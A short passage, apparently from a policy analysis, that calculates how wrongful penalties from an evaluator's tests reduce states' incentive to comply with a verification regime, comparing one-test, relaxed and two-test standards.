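But wrongful penalties also weaken the reason to comply. A state gains from complying only because compliance makes a penalty less likely. With one test, a state in breach has an 80% chance of a penalty and a compliant state 5%, so complying lowers the risk by 75 percentage points. If the evaluator relaxed its standards until it caught 95% of breaches but accused 40% of compliant models, complying would lower the risk by only 55 points.

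Requiring two tests also weakens deterrence, though less, because complying would then lower the risk by about 64 points. The states could compensate by raising the penalty by about 18%.
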